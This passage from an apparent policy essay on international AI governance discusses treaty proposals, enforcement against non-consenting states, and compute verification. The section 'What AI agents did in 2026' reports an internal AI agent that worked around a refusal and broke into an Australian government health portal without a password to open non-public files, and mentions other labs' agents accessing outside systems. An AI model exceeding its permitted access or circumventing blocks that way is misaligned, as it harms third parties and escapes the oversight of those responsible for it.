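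If most IAEA members never wanted a bomb, their compliance is weak evidence that penalties work. The agency still deserves some credit, because inspections reassure a state that its neighbours are keeping their promises too. Penalties mattered more in the few hard cases, with mixed results. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, but Iran also received sanctions relief in return, and the deal broke down after a change of government in the United States.

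A serious objection to the system is that it is unequal. Five NPT members may keep the weapons that the treaty forbids to the other members. The five accept inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer, and they still have their arsenals more than fifty years after promising to negotiate disarmament. The other members consented to these terms, and in 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. But many joined because the alternative was a world with more nuclear powers and less access to technology, so their consent doesn't show that they think the terms are fair.

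Unequal enforcement may do more damage. India won an exemption without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran, a member, was attacked by two nuclear-armed states, one of which has never joined. By Smith's test, power is domination when those who hold it don't answer to those subject to it, and here they don't. A frightened government might compare Iraq, which was invaded after it had disarmed, with North Korea, which built a bomb and has not been invaded, and conclude that complying is more dangerous.

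## Whether AI safety is a global public good

The case for compelling states applies to AI only if some part of AI is a global public good. Many scientists say that AI safety is one. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compared four such statements from 2024 and found that they differed on what the public good consists of. A group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice meant mainly safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the same month, emphasised scientific knowledge. A Chinese report emphasised the ability to govern AI, and a UN advisory body included all of these and more.

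"AI safety" can mean research into making AI systems safe, standards that developers follow, or a world in which no AI system causes a catastrophe. These three differ in whether anyone can be excluded from the benefit and in how much damage one uncooperative state can do.

### Safety research

A research finding, such as a method for testing AI systems, is non-rivalrous. But a company can make it excludable, at least for a while, by keeping it secret or patenting it. Blomquist and colleagues expect most findings to spread eventually, because AI safety researchers usually publish their papers and code. The chips, money and skilled people that the research needs are excludable and rivalrous.

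Governments may also want to keep some findings to themselves. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model, can help people spot dangerous behaviour but also help developers build more powerful systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that joint research could strengthen a rival's strategic capabilities or expose secrets about other sensitive technology.

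Some safety work is easier to share, and Blomquist and colleagues give testing protocols, incident response plans and basic shutdown mechanisms as examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares such work to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share even though they compete.

Safety knowledge is mostly a best-shot good, so not every state has to contribute to supplying it. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, put the technical problem in the same category as defending the Earth against asteroids. Companies may do too little of this research because they bear the whole cost while other people get much of the benefit, but a government can make up the shortfall by funding research itself. Getting developers to use the research is harder, and a discovery doesn't protect anyone if the developer of a dangerous system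 ignores it.

### Shared standards

Anyone can copy a published safety standard without using it up, but following it takes expert staff and functioning institutions, which many countries lack.

Whether a standard needs enforcement depends on what it requires. If it only sets a common format for reporting accidents, each developer gains by using the format the others use. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) calls this a coordination problem and contrasts it with races, in which a developer can gain at everyone else's expense. A standard that delays a profitable product by six months creates the second kind of problem, because a developer can gain by ignoring it while others comply. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) warns that states with less regulation might gain an edge, and that others would then weaken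 their own rules to keep up.

Governments can make some of the benefits of a safety standard excludable, for instance by letting only certified systems into their markets. The standard then works like a club, giving developers a reason to comply even if their own government doesn't require it. International standards can also grow out of national or local ones, as Blomquist and colleagues note happened with nuclear, aviation and food safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination doesn't require identical regulation everywhere, as long as governments attend to the gaps between their rules.

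### The absence of catastrophe

If no AI system ever causes a worldwide catastrophe, everyone benefits. No government could exclude Peru from that safety, and Peru could benefit from it without leaving less for Norway. Safety in this sense fits the definition of a global public good better than research or standards do.

The concept of a global public good doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with AI. Tallberg and colleagues describe a Dutch algorithm that wrongly demanded repayment of child benefits and pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. The government eventually resigned. This was a disaster for the Netherlands, but the Dutch could prevent a repeat without other countries' help.

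Preventing a worldwide catastrophe may be a weakest-link good. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the claim in its strongest form, arguing that people understand so little about controlling smarter-than-human AI that it would kill everyone no matter who built it. On this view, even a joint project by all the world's governments would be a weak link that left everyone unprotected.

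The least careful country sets the level of safety for every country only if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe and everyone else's precautions could not contain it. Both conditions are disputed. If good defences could stop a dangerous system, one country's lapse would still put others at risk, but countries with better defences would be safer, just as a country with a vaccine stockpile is better protected against bioterrorism.

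AI safety may also mean preventing more than one kind of catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) People could lose control of a system, someone could misuse a system that works as intended, or harm could accumulate over time. Preventing accumulated harm looks more like cutting greenhouse gas emissions, where total effort matters, than like eradicating smallpox.

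Even a weakest-link good doesn't require every state to accept the same obligations. Tallberg and colleagues observe that a handful of companies in the United States, China and Europe dominate AI development. A country with no large data centres can't train a frontier system, so its refusal to sign an agreement does little harm at first. It would do more harm if training became cheap, or if developers moved there to escape rules elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues would therefore put basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, which is now nearly everywhere.

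The last country still developing advanced AI, unlike the last country with smallpox, might gain a great deal by continuing alone. AI Impacts uses Barrett's term "mutual restraint" for goods that countries supply by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Barrett classifies enforcement as difficult for these goods.

### What AI agents did in 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as finding information on websites, with little supervision. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent running internally at OpenAI was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.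 There it found a way to make the server follow its instructions without a password and opened non-public files.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach during a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't notify Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off address. Staff first saw the email the next day. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

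The Medicare breach is good evidence that AI development in one country can spill over into another. Australia hadn't agreed to OpenAI's experiment and didn't know for almost twelve weeks that the agent had broken into a government server. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". But Australian inspectors can't easily supervise what an American company does in its own offices.

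Preventing a harm is not a global public good just because the harm crosses a border. Australia can raise the breach with OpenAI or the US government and repair its own server, and Malta is no less safe in the meantime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against breaking into computers. The breach is more like fumes from a smelter, which the duty to prevent cross-border harm could cover if the damage were serious, than like a virus surviving in its last country.

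The breach also provides very little evidence about extinction risk. Australia's deputy prime minister called its impact relatively minor. In 2022, a breach at the phone company Optus exposed the personal data of 9.5 million customers, and nobody blamed an AI agent. The Medicare case is worrying because the agent worked around a refusal and OpenAI took weeks to notice. Those failures would matter much more in a far more capable system, but they don't show that such a system is coming, that nobody could shut it down, or that it would kill people.

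### Disagreement about the risk

States that disagree about how dangerous AI is may also disagree about whether they are free-riding. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to deploy a powerful new system. A catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 1,000, whoever caused it, and being first to deploy would raise a state's payoff by 50. If both deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and the chance of catastrophe is the same as if only one deploys. The table gives one state's average payoff for three estimates of that chance.

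| What happens | 10% chance | 3% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state deploys | −50 | 20 | 40 |
| Only the other deploys | −100 | −30 | −10 |
| Both race | −75 | −5 | 15 |

If the other state will deploy anyway, racing leaves this state 25 better off in every column. The size of the danger makes no difference because the state is exposed to it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model, in which a danger that falls equally on all the players does not affect when they deploy.

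If a state can trust the other to hold back, its choice again depends on the danger. At 10%, neither state wants to deploy alone, so they need assurance rather than punishment. Assurance may be hard to get because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, a new government can abandon safety standards that the last one negotiated. At 3%, each state would deploy whatever the other did, and both would end up worse off than if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty above 25 for deploying would help them both. At 1%, each would rather both race than both hold back. A state that sincerely believes the 1% figure is like the reluctant tenth state in the earlier model, because by its own estimate an agreement leaves it worse off.

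Whether coercion looks like help or like an imposition can therefore depend on a disputed probability. No measurement settles the dispute, and neither does the Medicare breach. There is still an argument for precaution, because a state that is wrong about the 1% endangers everyone else as well as itself. But that argument would impose a safety margin on a government that disagrees, and it needs more support than the claim that the government is cheating.

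### Private benefits and the wish to win

The Manhattan Declaration promotes AI itself, not only its safety, as a global public good. That is hard to accept while companies charge for access and governments restrict exports. Blomquist and colleagues cite the January 2025 American limits on transferring AI technology as a step towards a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

The absence of an AI catastrophe would be a public good even if every benefit of AI were private, just as a stable climate is a public good even though steel companies keep their profits. Private benefits do make restraint expensive, because a developer that holds back loses income it would have kept, while everyone shares the resulting safety.

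A state with a clear lead has even less reason to agree to hold back. If it has a 90% chance of being first, racing gives it an average payoff of 15 at the 3% estimate and gives its rival −25, so only the rival wants both to hold back. The leader is also likely to be a large economy that others would struggle to punish.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that such a state would gain less from winning the race than it might expect. Making an advanced system do what its developers intend would remove only one of the risks, and some of the others could arise long after the race was over. Blomquist and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that a leading power might have enough at stake to pay for safety by itself, which would benefit everyone else. They also warn that uncoordinated moves by great powers could intensify the race. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of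 the research literature, finds that papers discussing competition broadly agree that it undermines safety, and disagree mainly about whether cooperation can be made credible and enforceable.

### Who gains from the label

Calling safety a global public good can help those who are already ahead. If everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and governments that build frontier systems can present themselves as only some of many contributors. Blomquist and colleagues regard this loss of accountability as a serious risk. They also cite postcolonial critics of climate policy, who object to treaties that impose uniform duties on countries that contributed very unequally to the problem. Poorer countries may reasonably fear that safety rules will slow their access to AI after richer countries have used it to get further ahead.

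These are good reasons to put the heaviest duties on those who create the danger and to give other countries a say in the rules, but they don't show that the danger isn't shared. A poor country that builds no frontier systems would also suffer in a catastrophe, and it has a stronger complaint against reckless developers than those developers have against it.

### Coeckelbergh's moral case

*The case for global governance of AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2024) makes an argument that doesn't depend on the weakest-link claim. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, argues that because AI is a powerful technology, people have a responsibility to make sure it benefits humanity as a whole and to deal with the harm it does, including manipulation, lost jobs, biased decisions and military uses. He concludes that national regulation isn't enough because these effects cross borders.

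The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Coeckelbergh is uneasy about the attention paid to extinction, because he thinks it empowers people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who create the problem and then claim to sell the solution. The argument also doesn't require a Hobbesian race in which every country abandons its standards. Even if the EU, the United States and China all regulate AI well, people elsewhere may be left with the risks, which he considers unjust.

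This makes his case broader than one based on public goods, but some parts of it are weaker grounds for compulsion. A government that uses biased software only on its own citizens may be committing a grave injustice, but other countries can prevent such bias at home whether or not that government does. Outsiders who wanted to intervene would have to appeal to human rights rather than free-riding.

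Coeckelbergh divides the objection from sovereignty into two. The first is that states *should not* hand power to a global body. He answers by repeating that there is a moral duty to deal with the risks. The second is that states *will not* hand over power, or will ignore the rules if they do. He cites the international governance of aviation and nuclear technology as proof that states can reach such agreements. He adds that global governance need not mean a world government, since it can work through councils and agreements.

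His moral answer is incomplete, because a state can have a duty to control its AI companies without other states having a right to force it to, and he doesn't explain what would give them that right. His factual answer shows that governments often accept international rules when they see an advantage in them, but not what happens when a powerful state sees none. Even in his nuclear example, India stayed outside the main treaty and built nuclear weapons.

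## What proposals for international AI oversight would do to states that refuse

Proposals for international AI oversight range from a panel of scientists to a treaty whose members could bomb a data centre. How much coercion each one needs depends on how it would treat members that break its rules, states that withdraw and states that never join.

### Bodies that need only consent

The UN already has two bodies of the mildest kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can order a government to do anything, so a government can ignore the panel's findings without breaking a rule, and it can read them even if it never takes part. Such refusals do little harm, because safety research is mostly a best-shot good and doesn't need every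 state's help.

Shared standards put slightly more pressure on states. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) proposes that governments cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, accident reports and the recognition of one another's safety assessments. He expects them to do so because acting separately is expensive. If a country stays out, its companies may have to repeat the same tests in every market, though this is not intended as a punishment. But if other countries stopped buying systems that lacked a recognised assessment, the standard would become a club.

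A state can be outside an AI governance initiative without having refused to join. Stauffacher cites a UN advisory body's 2024 finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the main initiatives. Some of these initiatives, such as the G7's, were never open to all countries.

### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. For projects above some threshold of capability or compute, the agency could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also restrict deployment and set security requirements.

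The IAEA has only some of those powers. It inspects and audits nuclear material, but national regulators license power stations and decide how many a country may run. The agency's safety standards are mostly advice to those regulators. An agency that could keep a commercial product off the market would be closer to the authority in Baruch's plan, which would have licensed even the safer kinds of nuclear work.

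The IAEA checks whether countries are keeping the promise most of them made in the NPT never to acquire nuclear weapons. No comparable treaty limits how powerful a country's AI systems may be, and OpenAI's leaders didn't propose one when they suggested a similar agency for AI. They suggested that companies start by voluntarily following some of the future agency's rules, and that individual countries then write them into law. They didn't explain what would happen to a country that refused.

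If governments copied the IAEA's procedure unchanged, an AI agency would report a member in breach to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto penalties against themselves. A member could withdraw after giving notice. A state outside the agreement would be in India's position, free to carry on but perhaps unable to buy what it needed.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. He praised the IAEA for its expertise and noted that its regulatory role was limited, so he seems to have had a weaker body in mind than OpenAI's leaders did. A month later, he told the Security Council that a new UN body could also draw on the UN's civil aviation organisation or its climate science panel. The climate panel only assesses research, so his support for an "IAEA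 for AI" didn't commit him to a body with regulatory powers.

The advisory body that Guterres appointed that autumn was even more cautious. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it declined to recommend an international AI agency for the time being, though it thought states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It did recommend a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, which the General Assembly then created. At the UN, the 2023 proposal for an agency like the IAEA therefore led to two bodies that rely only on states' consent.

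Wasil argues that the stronger version stalled partly because experts still dispute whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas governments founded the IAEA after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. He also doubts that an agency could hold a major power to its promises. In 2024, the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the executive council of the body that polices the chemical weapons ban, and the United States imposed sanctions, but that body never opened an official investigation into the alleged use.

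Wasil still thinks such agencies are worth having, because they give governments information they can trust. He expects compliance to vary with politics, so he would use an agreement to gain time for safety research, not to prevent advanced AI forever. The research might happen in a joint international laboratory, an idea that Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, called the "Island" model. Work on superintelligence would be legal only there, whereas CERN, to which people often compare the laboratory, never had to stop anyone else from doing particle physics. States could join the laboratory by consent, but the ban on work elsewhere would also have to apply to those that didn't join.

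### A narrow treaty with access as the reward

Stauffacher models his proposal on banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and left other banking supervision to each country. Stauffacher would likewise have binding international rules cover only loss of control over the most advanced AI systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. He takes this list from the *Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks*, which the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched with ICT4Peace and others in July 2026.

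The binding rules would cover only systems that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations to train and could do far more than earlier ones. The UN's scientific panel would review that threshold regularly. Outside those rules, states would regulate AI as they liked.

In return, poorer countries would get help adapting open AI models, shared regional computing centres, and money for electricity and training. Stauffacher borrows this bargain from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). He warns that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear technology promised under that treaty never fully arrived, so the help with AI would have to come early and with funding.

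He proposes no penalty for breach, withdrawal or refusal. A treaty could make access conditional on good behaviour, but he also wants development banks to fund open models as global public goods, which anyone can download, including states outside the treaty. Governments could still withhold computing time and grants, but those matter most to poor countries, which aren't building frontier systems. The United States and China have their own chips and money, so they would gain least from the bargain, even though their participation matters most.

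Stauffacher replies that avoiding outcomes that endanger every country doesn't seriously constrain any country's development. A government that shares his view of the danger may well agree, but one that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would see only a limit on its best systems. His stronger argument is that the rules depend on what a system can do, not who built it, so American and Chinese developers would have the same duties. At least neither government would have to accept a limit that its rival escaped.

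### Certification and the loss of markets

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, think the nuclear model suits AI badly. The permanent members of the Security Council all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge. Foreign inspectors at a leading AI company might also learn its secrets. The paper therefore proposes that national regulators oversee the companies and that a new International AI Organization check the regulators. The organization would certify a whole country if its laws met international standards and it could enforce them.

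In their example, governments would license AI models that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, the companies that trained them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to that country. Aviation already works in a similar way. American officials assess whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can keep out airlines from countries that don't.

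The same penalty would apply to any state without a certificate, whether it is a member in breach, a state that withdraws or one that never joined. That makes the scheme simple to run, but it treats a country that never made a promise like one that broke one. As in Nordhaus's climate club, a state that never joined would keep its legal sovereignty but could lose trade it already had.

The loss would grow as AI spread through the economy. A ban that at first covered mainly software would extend to cars and medicines once companies used AI to design them. By then the importing countries would also lose more by enforcing the ban, and each would prefer to leave enforcement to the others.

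Trager and colleagues suggest making trade bans against uncertified countries a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from an uncertified neighbour would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade. If the United States left, for instance, Germany would have to ban American AI products or lose access to the other certified markets. Germany and countries like it might well prefer to drop the rule requiring bans. Trager and colleagues think the scheme could then shrink to the weaker version, in which bans are optional, if it survived at all. Like the FATF's lists, the penalty would work best on countries that others can cut off without much harm to themselves.

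The scheme treats countries that can't comply more leniently than those that refuse. The new organisation could monitor companies for a government that lacked its own experts, so a country need not go uncertified just because it is poor. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could accept every rule for its companies and still have its army build a dangerous system.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, but governments may accept such enforcement mainly where they expect to comply easily. No government has yet created the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, and its certificates would be of little use until several large markets required them.

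### MIRI's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. No government adopted it. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a proposed treaty to match *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more detailed than the 2023 draft, especially about states that refuse.

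Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would start licensing. That is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that might make powerful AI cheaper to train.

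An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the system. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run between the two limits, wherever it took place. Other members could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. A member such as Brazil would therefore consent in advance to rules it could neither vote on nor block. The UN Charter gives five countries a veto, but amending it still requires two-thirds of the members to ratify the change.

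A member accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The Council decides by consensus, so it couldn't find the United States or China in breach without that country's agreement. But a member with credible evidence could take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council, which would review them afterwards. In a dispute between the United States and China, the final penalty would therefore depend on what one was willing to do to the other.

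Under the terms Scher and colleagues propose, a member could withdraw after twelve months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues designed these terms with North Korea's exit from the NPT in mind. They also mention stricter options that would work like a forfeitable deposit, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

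Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that refuses to join. They would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, including those in phones and laptops. The state could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues note that members could end this access too. If credible evidence showed that the state was trying to build superintelligence, members could use force as a last resort, normally after trying sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council.

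The draft doesn't authorise force against a country just for refusing to join. Its definitions narrow that protection, however, by counting any unauthorised training run over the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-member that used slightly more than a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's training compute would be covered by that definition, even if it were only trying to build a better translation system.

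Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, members could own AI chips without provoking other states, which the proposal describes as a positive incentive to join. By Nozick's test this looks more like a threat, since countries can normally own chips anyway. The proposal also relies on American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, and on sanctions where that isn't enough.

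Members would agree not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression, but under the law of treaties this agreement couldn't take away a non-member's rights under the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence, which they think may require pre-emptive action against a threat this fast and large. They list the disputed strikes on Iran in June 2025 among their precedents, though they note that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it works. The IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes, and inspectors could likewise lose track of a country's remaining chips if it hid them after its data centres were bombed.

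The case for such measures depends on the claim that superintelligence built anywhere would probably kill everyone. If that is right, a state outside the treaty has no more right to build it than to release smallpox, and the state's lack of consent hardly matters. Otherwise, the treaty authorises attacks on a country for writing software. Scher and colleagues think governments that expect to benefit from superintelligence are mistaken, but want the threat to deter them even if they are sincere. The threat is therefore aimed at states that disagree about the risk as well as at free riders. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with voluntary transparency between the United States and China.

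Taiwan would be an unusual outsider because it makes most of the world's AI chips but most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT, and they hope for a similar arrangement on AI.

### Sabotage without an institution

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of coercion that needs no treaty, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI has reason to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. A rival that expects sabotage may not make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

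States don't join or consent to such an arrangement, so they can't break its rules or withdraw from it. They also don't have to agree about the risk of extinction, because fear of losing to a rival is enough of a motive. Unlike the proposed institutions, this threat could therefore restrain the United States and China even if neither had accepted any limit.

Sabotage also lets each state judge its own case. A government could sabotage a rival's project because it was dangerous or because the rival was winning, and outsiders might not be able to tell which. MIRI's draft at least requires a public statement of reasons and forbids using an attack to seize territory or change a regime. Weak states would gain little from sabotage, since they could not threaten a superpower and might not escape the damage. Stauffacher reports that strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in 2026 disrupted banking,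 payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

### Doubts about central control

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared possible AI bodies with older ones for trade, security and the environment. A central body can carry more political weight than a dozen small ones, and it is cheaper for poor countries to follow. But it can also be slow to adapt, and strict rules tend to deter states from joining. They conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than many separate ones, because it might be hard to replace.

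This is a serious problem for a treaty like MIRI's. The chips and training methods it covers might change within a few years, but its Council could amend the text only if the United States and China agreed. The draft partly deals with this by letting the head of its technical body tighten some limits for thirty days in an emergency, but it provides no similarly quick way to remove a rule that turns out to be useless.

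The American policy analyst Dean Ball would rely much less on governments. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that a government authorise and oversee private organisations, which would certify AI developers that choose to take part. Certified companies would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models, and companies that stayed out would just go without it. Private certifiers might keep up with the technology better than a treaty body, and a government would have less direct power to abuse.

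Ball's scheme gives American companies a reason to behave well because they can be sued in American courts, but it offers little to a company that is safe from those lawsuits. Other governments could copy the scheme, each with its own certifiers, but it would do nothing about a government that refused. This gap matters little if a careless developer can harm only its own customers, but it matters a great deal if one reckless developer could endanger everyone.

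### Which proposals survive if states may not coerce one another

| Proposal | Member in breach | Withdrawing state | Outsider | Without coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels, dialogues and shared standards | Criticism | Loses its say | Perhaps repeated tests | Survives |
| Agency with the IAEA's procedure | Report to the Security Council | Leaves after notice | Suppliers may refuse to sell | Inspects only the willing |
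| Stauffacher's narrow treaty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | Survives |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Loses markets | Loses markets | Loses markets | Depends on whether refusing trade is coercion |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Loss of chips, sanctions or force | Gives up chips; force if it builds superintelligence | No AI chips; force if it builds superintelligence | A pact among the willing |
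| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrence | Has no members | Has no members | Sabotage | Fails |

If sovereignty, as a moral claim, forbids states to penalise anyone who hasn't agreed to the penalty, then whether certification is permissible depends on the disputed question of what baseline to measure a penalty against. Declining to start buying a country's AI products seems compatible with its sovereignty, but stopping purchases it has relied on for years is harder to defend. The scheme might therefore have to exempt countries that already export AI products, which are the ones it most needs to influence.

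MIRI's treaty could still bind its members, since they would have accepted its penalties by joining. But they couldn't use the treaty to justify force against states that never signed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That delay would be useful, but far shorter than the decades they think safety research may need.

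Even if sovereignty allows coercion, the institutions would still need American and Chinese consent. A certification scheme would struggle to punish either country, and MIRI's Council couldn't rule against one of them without that country's agreement. The argument about sovereignty therefore matters mostly for what may be done to the other 190 or so states, which have good reason to ask who writes the rules. Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier AI seats on the governing board, which comes closer than MIRI's draft to meeting Stilz's demand that the people facing coercion have a say. MIRI's draft lets the Council invite other members to its discussions but gives them no vote.

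Sabotage would violate a moral rule against coercion more clearly than any of the institutions would. But it is the only option here that a government could use without persuading anyone else. If states rejected every institution with penalties, the threat of sabotage would remain, with no agreed limits on when to use it.

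## Whether an AI agreement could be checked and enforced

A government tempted to break an AI agreement will consider whether it would be caught and whether the penalty would hurt. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he would like AI to develop more slowly, but that it is very hard to get an enforceable agreement with geopolitical rivals.

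### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement could limit how many AI chips a country has, how much computing goes into a training run, or which models companies may release. To check any of these rules, inspectors would probably start with the chips, because a building full of hardware is harder to hide than a file. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job into three parts: making sure that monitored chips aren't used to break the rules, that new chips go to monitored sites, and that nobody has a hidden stock of chips.

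In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed what states could already verify and what they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already verify that partners were using pooled resources as agreed, for instance in a joint laboratory. They couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, which most of the stricter treaty proposals need, but Harack and colleagues expected this to become possible within the five years. Detailed rules on AI weapons would remain hard to check, because armies don't want foreigners to examine their systems.

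The table draws mainly on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The intrusiveness ratings are rough.

| Method | What it could check | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Low; needs no permission | In use |
| Sales records and a chip registry | Who owns the chips | Moderate | Trade data exist; a registry is feasible soon |
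| Inspectors on site | Declared chips and equipment | High | Possible now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any violation | Moderate to high | Possible now, but of uncertain reliability |
| Devices attached to networks and power supplies | Training runs and the use of models | Moderate if the data stay encrypted | Needs development |
| Confidential computing | Which code ran on which data | Low if it works | Commercial versions exist |
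| Meters and off-switches inside chips | How much computing a chip does | High if outsiders can disable it | Needs years of research |

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but a government that plans to cheat can choose staff who are loyal to it. Inspectors can count chips but can't tell by looking at a chip what it is computing.

### Checking a model without seeing it

Suppose China wants proof that an American company has tested a model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The company won't hand over the model. China may not want to reveal its test questions either, since they could be dangerous and a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

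Harack and colleagues propose a way round this. During training, the company's computers produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify the data without revealing them. The company later brings its model and data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes, run the test and release only the result.

Parts of this already work, though the neutral data centre is still only a proposal. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without exposing the data. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, makes this possible. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a determined American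 or Chinese attempt to break it.

New on-chip meters would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. Harack and colleagues think that devices attached to existing equipment might need only months of focused work. A later paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), proposes using the data passing between a data centre and the outside world as evidence of what its chips did.

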